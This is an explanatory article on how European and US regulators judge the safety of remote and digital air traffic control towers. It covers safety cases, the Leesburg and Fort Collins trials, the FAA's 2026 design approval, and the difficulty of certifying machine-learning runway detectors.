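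## How regulators decide whether a design is safe enough

Regulators have to decide whether a remote tower is safe enough before it enters service, because it would take decades of operation to show that serious incursions are rare. They base the decision on a safety case that combines tests, calculations and records of how engineers built the system.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim about a particular system, place and use. "The remote tower is safe" is too vague to test. A better claim is that controllers can use this system at this single-runway airport, for up to 20 movements an hour, without raising the risk of a serious incursion. The operator divides that into smaller claims until each one is narrow enough to check. One of them might concern a frozen or delayed picture:

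| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Undetected false pictures are rare enough for this airport |
| Argument | Monitors catch nearly all freezes and delays, and careful development makes the rest rare |
| Evidence | Results of deliberately caused faults, software development records, logs from a long trial |
| Assumptions | One runway, at most 20 movements an hour, controllers who stop traffic when the alarm sounds |
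| Monitoring after opening | A count of false pictures that someone noticed before the alarm did |

Good evidence can fail to support the whole claim. For example, deliberately causing faults tests the monitors only against the kinds of fault that someone thought of.

Assumptions can also stop being true after the tower opens. A new flying school, for example, might raise traffic from 20 to 30 movements an hour. The operator therefore decides in advance what to count and what result would reopen the safety case. The FAA's June 2024 draft limit would allow a system to show an undetected false picture about once every 1,100 hours, or about five times a year at an airport open 16 hours a day. If staff found 12 in the first year, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because a system within the limit would produce that many in at most about 1% of years.

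A safety case can become a paperwork exercise. A British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that probably caused the fire. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

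### Europe: the operator justifies its own change

Under EU Regulation 2017/373, an air traffic service provider that wants to replace a conventional tower with a remote one must assess the change and argue that the service will be safe. The assessment covers equipment, people and procedures, including how the service will work when something fails. The provider notifies its regulator, which decides whether to review the case based on the risk. If the regulator reviews the case, the service cannot open until the regulator approves it.

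The provider normally has to show that the changed service will be at least as safe as the old one, but the regulation also lets it justify a permanent reduction in safety by pointing to other benefits. In principle, a provider could justify a slightly worse view of the airfield in exchange for longer opening hours, although it would have to make that argument openly.

SESAR's safety method, which its research on remote towers for single airports followed, shows how a provider can set numerical targets. Analysts first ask what the tower must do when everything works, such as letting the controller see that the runway is clear. They then list the hazards that failures could cause, sort them by severity and share out the tolerable risk:

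allowed rate of each hazard = tolerable rate for that severity ÷ (number of hazards × impact factor)

The impact factor is larger than 1 for a hazard that would do more harm than others of the same severity, for example by affecting several aircraft at once. Suppose the tolerable rate is one event per 100,000 movements, divided equally among 25 hazards, each with an impact factor of 1. Each hazard may then occur at most 4 × 10⁻⁷ times per movement, or about once in 125 years at an airport with 20,000 movements a year. Engineers use fault trees to divide that allowance among cameras, links, software and people.

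The safety targets depend on how analysts count hazards. A frozen picture and a delayed picture each get a share of the allowable risk if analysts treat them as two hazards, but must fit within a single share if analysts combine them. A longer list of hazards also makes every target stricter, even though the tower has not changed. The targets help find weak parts of a design, but they are less precise than they look.

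EASA's guidance on remote towers recommends what a provider should consider, including the video picture, contingency plans and training, but leaves most of the numbers to the provider. This lets a quiet heliport and a busy airline airport use different equipment. However, even a small provider has to do a lot of analysis, which its regulator must be able to judge. EU rules adopted in 2023 move some of this work to manufacturers by requiring certification or declarations of compliance for certain air traffic equipment.

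The FAA decided that Europe's technical standard would not suit its plans because the agency wanted one set of minimum requirements that a manufacturer could meet for every airport of a given type. According to the FAA's *Plan and Schedule for System Design Approval of Remote Tower Systems* (2023), a report to Congress, the European standard requires viewing distances to be worked out for each airport and leaves many other values to the service provider.

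### The United States: first the design, then each site

The FAA derives its requirements in stages. It lists what controllers need to see, assesses the hazards and then sets limits to control them. A manufacturer has to show that its design meets the requirements, and each airport then has to show that it has installed and will use the approved design properly. The FAA's *Remote Tower (RT) Systems for Non-Federal Applications* (2022), a draft circular that the agency still listed in August 2026, sets out the steps:

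| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Intake | The manufacturer submits five documents, including a concept of operations and a first hazard assessment |
| Design reviews | The FAA reviews the plans, requirements, architecture, hardware, software and test results |
| System evaluation | The FAA runs the installed system for an extended period, such as 30 days, and checks its logs and manuals |
| Controller evaluation | Controllers first watch the screens while a conventional or mobile tower handles the traffic, then control live traffic from the screens |
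| Design approval | The FAA issues a letter with any operating limits and adds the system to a list of approved equipment |
| Site planning | The airport plans the layout, the security and the distances at which controllers must see objects |
| Site evaluation and inspection | The FAA checks which services the system can support there and inspects the installation |
| Oversight | An FAA inspector typically visits once a year |

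The airport must also agree with the FAA on how to operate and maintain the system. The agreement can include a procedure for a complete loss of the video picture. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the FAA can close the site's installation or withdraw the design approval.

Most of the design reviews concern documents rather than the picture on the screen, because the 30-day test provides limited evidence. A system exactly at the limit, with one undetected false picture every 1,100 hours, would have about a 52% chance of completing the test's 720 hours without one, so the test would barely distinguish it from a perfect system. The FAA therefore also wants evidence that the manufacturer specified the software carefully, checked it against the specification and looked for failures that could disable both main and backup equipment.

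Approving the design once saves later airports from repeating this work, but it puts a large cost on the first manufacturer and means one difficult application can delay the whole programme. The FAA told Congress that it couldn't handle two applicants at once without extending both schedules.

### Leesburg and Fort Collins

Saab's system at Leesburg, Virginia, handled live traffic for about five years without ever receiving design approval. The FAA's report to Congress gives most of the dates:

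| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Controllers begin live service |
| September 2021 | The FAA declares the system operationally viable |
| February 2022 | The FAA releases its technical requirements and draft approval process to manufacturers |
| July 2022 | Saab begins submitting its approval documents |
| September–December 2022 | Saab and the FAA discuss deficiencies in the documents |
| 7 February 2023 | Saab withdraws its application |
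| June 2023 | Remote service ends |

The 2021 decision covered only airports with visual flight rules traffic, a single runway of up to 5,500 feet and Class D airspace. It meant that the system gave controllers the visual information they needed in routine conditions, but it did not settle how the system would behave when a component failed.

The FAA found that Saab had not followed a typical development process for air traffic equipment. Many required documents, such as specifications for bought-in components, did not exist, and Saab was reconstructing them from the finished system. Saab said auditors had found it compliant with some European standards, but according to the FAA it did not supply supporting data. After Saab withdrew, the FAA said it could not rule out the system showing controllers false information, and that keeping it in use posed an "unacceptable level of risk".

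Aviation organisations and elected officials opposed the closure, and an industry coalition later blamed the FAA for being slow to set clear standards. The FAA's own report supports part of that complaint. In it, the agency acknowledges that the requirements weren't available when manufacturers were developing their systems. Saab received them more than three years after live service began and five months after the FAA called the company's system viable. Even if everything had gone well, the FAA did not expect to approve the design before 2024. According to the agency, Saab decided that approval was not worth the investment.

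These accounts are compatible. The FAA did not have enough evidence to approve Saab's system, partly because it told Saab what evidence it wanted only after Saab had built the system.

The critics could also have argued that the tower's five years of service were a chance to collect evidence. If the tower was open 12 hours a day, it operated for about 21,900 hours. At the June 2024 limit, it would have shown about 20 undetected false pictures in that time. If it had shown none, that would have supported, with 95% confidence, a rate less than one-sixth of the limit. But this would have required an independent check on the picture throughout, and the result would have applied only to that software in the conditions at Leesburg. The FAA's report cites no false pictures at Leesburg. The FAA objected that Saab had not shown they were unlikely, which was a reasonable ground for refusing a design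 approval that would let other airports buy the system. It was a weaker ground for closing a working tower, although a mobile tower was available to replace it.

Europe's acceptance of similar equipment did not resolve the dispute, because the FAA wanted to use it differently. The agency said many foreign remote towers served quiet airports with only scheduled instrument flights, and that controllers there also had certified radar displays. The FAA intended to approve systems that worked without radar. An American controller would therefore depend more on the cameras, while handling traffic that was harder to predict.

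The trial at Fort Collins, Colorado, ended because Searidge Technologies' system did not get through the first phase of testing. Controllers evaluating it at the two-runway airport reported significant deficiencies in what it could do, and the FAA ordered the company to stop work and asked for a plan to correct them. Saab's system, by contrast, had passed the controllers' evaluation but lacked development evidence.

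### Atlantic City and the 2026 approval

After these trials, the FAA stopped evaluating new systems at individual airports and required manufacturers to test at its technical centre in Atlantic City, New Jersey. It said that airports had come to rely on equipment it had not approved, and that a test at one airport covers only the conditions there. The FAA also began asking for key documents before installation, so that manufacturers would learn earlier if their records were inadequate.

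Frequentis installed a prototype at Atlantic City International Airport in 2022. According to EconoTimes, the FAA's tests there covered the system's latency and its response to equipment failures, among other things. In the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, Congress directed the agency to establish a formal programme. The FAA approved the design in September 2026. According to *Frequentis erhält FAA-Freigabe für Digital Tower* (Boese, 2026), the approval confirms that the design meets the agency's requirements for safety, human factors, and visual and technical performance.

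The FAA kept some testing at working airports. Florida had paid for the system at Bartow so that the airport could serve as a test site, and Airport Improvement reported plans for controllers to begin testing it on live traffic in January 2026, eight months before the design approval. Testing there carried less risk of repeating what happened at Leesburg because Bartow already had a conventional tower.

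The approval covers airports with one runway, in Class D airspace, where the airport or another local sponsor owns the system and controllers work under the FAA's contract tower programme. The FAA says it has more work to do before federally owned towers can use digital systems. An airport with two runways or a system that adds surveillance data would need a new hazard assessment. The 2022 draft circular also assumes that the control room is on the airport and serves only that airport. Using Bartow's control room for Winter Haven as well would fall outside that scope, unless the FAA has widened it or does so later.

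A system with an approved design may still be unable to provide some services in some weather. The approval letter sets any general limits, and the evaluation at each airport determines which services the picture can support there. Airports also have to plan for the objects that are hardest to see. The FAA's requirements specify visual range in clear daylight, so the approval alone doesn't show that a controller could find a dark aircraft in rain. Approval also leaves in place the restrictions in the 2021 assessment, such as the ban on tower-applied visual separation.

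The FAA's request for up to 50 systems over five years requires manufacturers to complete the design approval process, according to the procurement listing site Govly. No manufacturer had an approval when proposals were due on 26 June 2026. If several companies now apply for approval, the small number of specialist reviewers could become the main cause of delay.

### Why learned components strain these methods

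The draft circular accepts DO-278A, a standard for air traffic software, as one way to show that a manufacturer has developed its software properly. Under the standard, engineers break each system requirement into smaller ones, trace those to the code that implements them, and test the result. At the stricter levels, they also measure which parts of the code the tests run. If they find code with no matching requirement, they have to explain it or remove it.

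Suppose a programmer writes a rule that triggers an alert when a vehicle crosses the painted line. A reviewer can find the requirement, the line of code and the test for it. If the alert fails, the reviewer can usually tell which of the three was wrong.

A neural network that finds vehicles in camera images has very little code to trace. The code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and processing a single image may run nearly all of it. Tests can therefore cover every line without showing whether the network can find a truck at night. The network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, and no reviewer can match any one of them to the requirement to detect trucks.

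Engineers can still list the conditions at the airport, check that the training images include each one, and record how well the network performs in each. This could show that the training data contain few images of fire trucks driving in a line at night, the kind of group that LaGuardia's rule-based system failed to track. But these checks do not explain why the network missed a particular truck, or guarantee that it will detect a slightly different one.

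Updates are also a problem, because retraining a network to detect deer better can change how it detects trucks. The manufacturer must therefore repeat the old tests as well as run new ones. Under the draft circular, an airport cannot install a new configuration until the FAA approves it, except for minor changes that don't affect software and are made under a process the FAA has agreed to. The FAA wants its new towers supported for 20 years, so retraining a detector twice a year would mean up to 40 approvals. Manufacturers might leave known weaknesses uncorrected because of the cost. The FAA could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance on a fixed set of tests for retrained versions, but a detector developed to pass those tests might do worse in situations they don't cover.

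### How much authority the software has

EASA classifies AI systems partly by how authority is divided between the person and the software. The levels in its 2024 concept paper could apply to a tower as follows:

| Level | Division of authority | Possible tower example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Software helps a person take in information | Boxes around vehicles near the runway |
| 1B | Software helps a person decide | A suggestion to send an arrival around |
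| 2A | Software carries out tasks under a person's direction | Sending taxi routes that the controller has chosen |
| 2B | Software decides and acts while a person supervises | Issuing routine taxi clearances |
| 3A | Software decides and acts, and a person can override it | Running a quiet airport with a controller on call |
| 3B | Software decides and acts, and nobody can override it | Running an airport with no controller |

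The concept paper gives guidance for levels 1 and 2 and leaves level 3 for later. In November 2025, EASA turned much of this work into a formal rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal covers machine learning at levels 1 and 2, including how developers build and check the software, how people work with it, and ethics. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply these general requirements to specific areas of aviation. A tower operator would need the second proposal because the general requirements cannot specify how reliably a detector must find a truck.

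The EU AI Act affects air traffic control mainly through aviation law. The Act requires the EU to take the Act's rules for high-risk AI into account when writing aviation rules on safety components, including rules for air traffic service providers and their equipment. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components for managing road traffic but does not mention air traffic. EASA's proposals are therefore likely to matter more to a tower than the Act itself.

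SAE International and EUROCAE have been developing a joint standard (SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324) for aviation products that use machine learning since 2019. It supplements the usual development process with steps for specifying, collecting and checking data. The work has focused on models that stop learning before they enter service, because a model that kept learning could change after its final test.

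The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) makes the same distinction between "learned" and "learning" AI. It recommends starting with lower-risk uses and building on existing aviation safety rules and industry standards. It also warns against personifying AI, because people and organisations remain responsible for the system. The roadmap describes how the FAA intends to develop its methods, but does not set a standard for manufacturers to meet.

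### A runway alert that advises, and one that can stop a take-off

Suppose a manufacturer wants to add a machine-learning detector to a digital tower. The detector monitors the runway through the cameras and sounds an alert if it finds a vehicle, person or animal there while an aircraft is about to take off. The controller decides what to do.

The FAA has already given design approval to a tool that informs controllers. General Aviation News' *FAA approves uAvionix tower surveillance system* (2025) reports that it approved a situational awareness display for contract towers, starting at Glacier Park International Airport in Montana. But showing controllers where aircraft are is easier to justify than interpreting a camera image and deciding whether to raise an alarm.

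The manufacturer might argue that an advisory alert needs little evidence, because the controller remains responsible and can work without it. That argument fails if controllers come to treat the alert's silence as proof that the runway is clear, so a regulator would need support for at least these claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The detector finds objects that matter in the conditions where the airport will use it | Staged tests with real vehicles, by day and night and in bad weather |
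| False alerts are rare enough for controllers to respond to the real ones | A long trial with the alert hidden from working controllers |
| Controllers keep checking the runway | Simulator tests with suppressed alerts, and eye tracking before and after installation |
| Controllers know when the detector is not working | Tests with dirty, frozen and disconnected cameras |

The tests must cover difficult conditions separately. Showing a 95% detection rate takes 59 randomly chosen tests, and a detector that always failed in a condition making up 2% of cases would still have about a 30% chance of passing them all. Repeating the 59 tests for every combination of four kinds of light, five kinds of weather, six kinds of object and five parts of the runway would take 35,400 detections. A manufacturer would have to argue that some combinations are alike, or switch the alert off in conditions it hasn't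 tested.

The manufacturer must also show which equipment the alert system shares with the rest of the tower. If the system uses the same video as the controller's screens, a frozen picture can cause both the controller and the alert system to make errors. Using a separate camera or radar would make the alerts more useful when the video freezes, but regulators would have another system to approve.

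If the software could also stop a take-off that the controller has cleared, by switching on red lights in front of the aircraft, EASA's classification would probably put this function at level 2B or higher, because it acts without the controller's direction. Automatic runway lights like those at LaGuardia can already stop a cleared take-off, because pilots must not continue past them when they are red. Those systems use rules and surveillance tracks, whereas here a learned detector would trigger the lights.

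The regulator would then have to consider the harm from false stops as well as from missed objects. At an airport with 25,000 take-offs a year, one false stop per thousand take-offs would mean 25 a year. A false stop would usually cause only a short delay if the aircraft were still waiting. But if the lights were active for the 60 seconds before lift-off and the aircraft was rolling for the last 20, about eight of the 25 would come during the take-off roll. A pilot might then brake hard at high speed and run off the end of the runway.

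One remedy is to prevent the learned detector from switching on the lights once the aircraft has started to roll. A short, conventionally written program could enforce this, and reviewers could trace it in the usual way. The program would need a reliable measurement of the aircraft's movement from a source other than the learned detector. But the lights would not help if a truck entered the runway during the roll, so the controller would still have to warn the pilot by radio.

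The safety case would also need a rule for when the controller believes the lights are wrong. A controller who can see that the detector has mistaken a shadow for a truck needs a way to turn the lights off. But if overriding takes one quick press, controllers may do it by habit after several false stops. The operator would have to test for this with controllers and record every override, including what was actually on the runway.

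The regulator should also require stricter development standards for the function that stops the take-off, and evidence that the lights will go to a known state, on or off, if the detector fails. If they stay off, the controller has to stop unsafe take-offs and must know at once that the automatic protection has gone. Leaving them on closes the runway until someone overrides them, which could keep a medical flight on the ground. The right choice depends on whether the controller can still see the runway, so one setting may not suit every fault.
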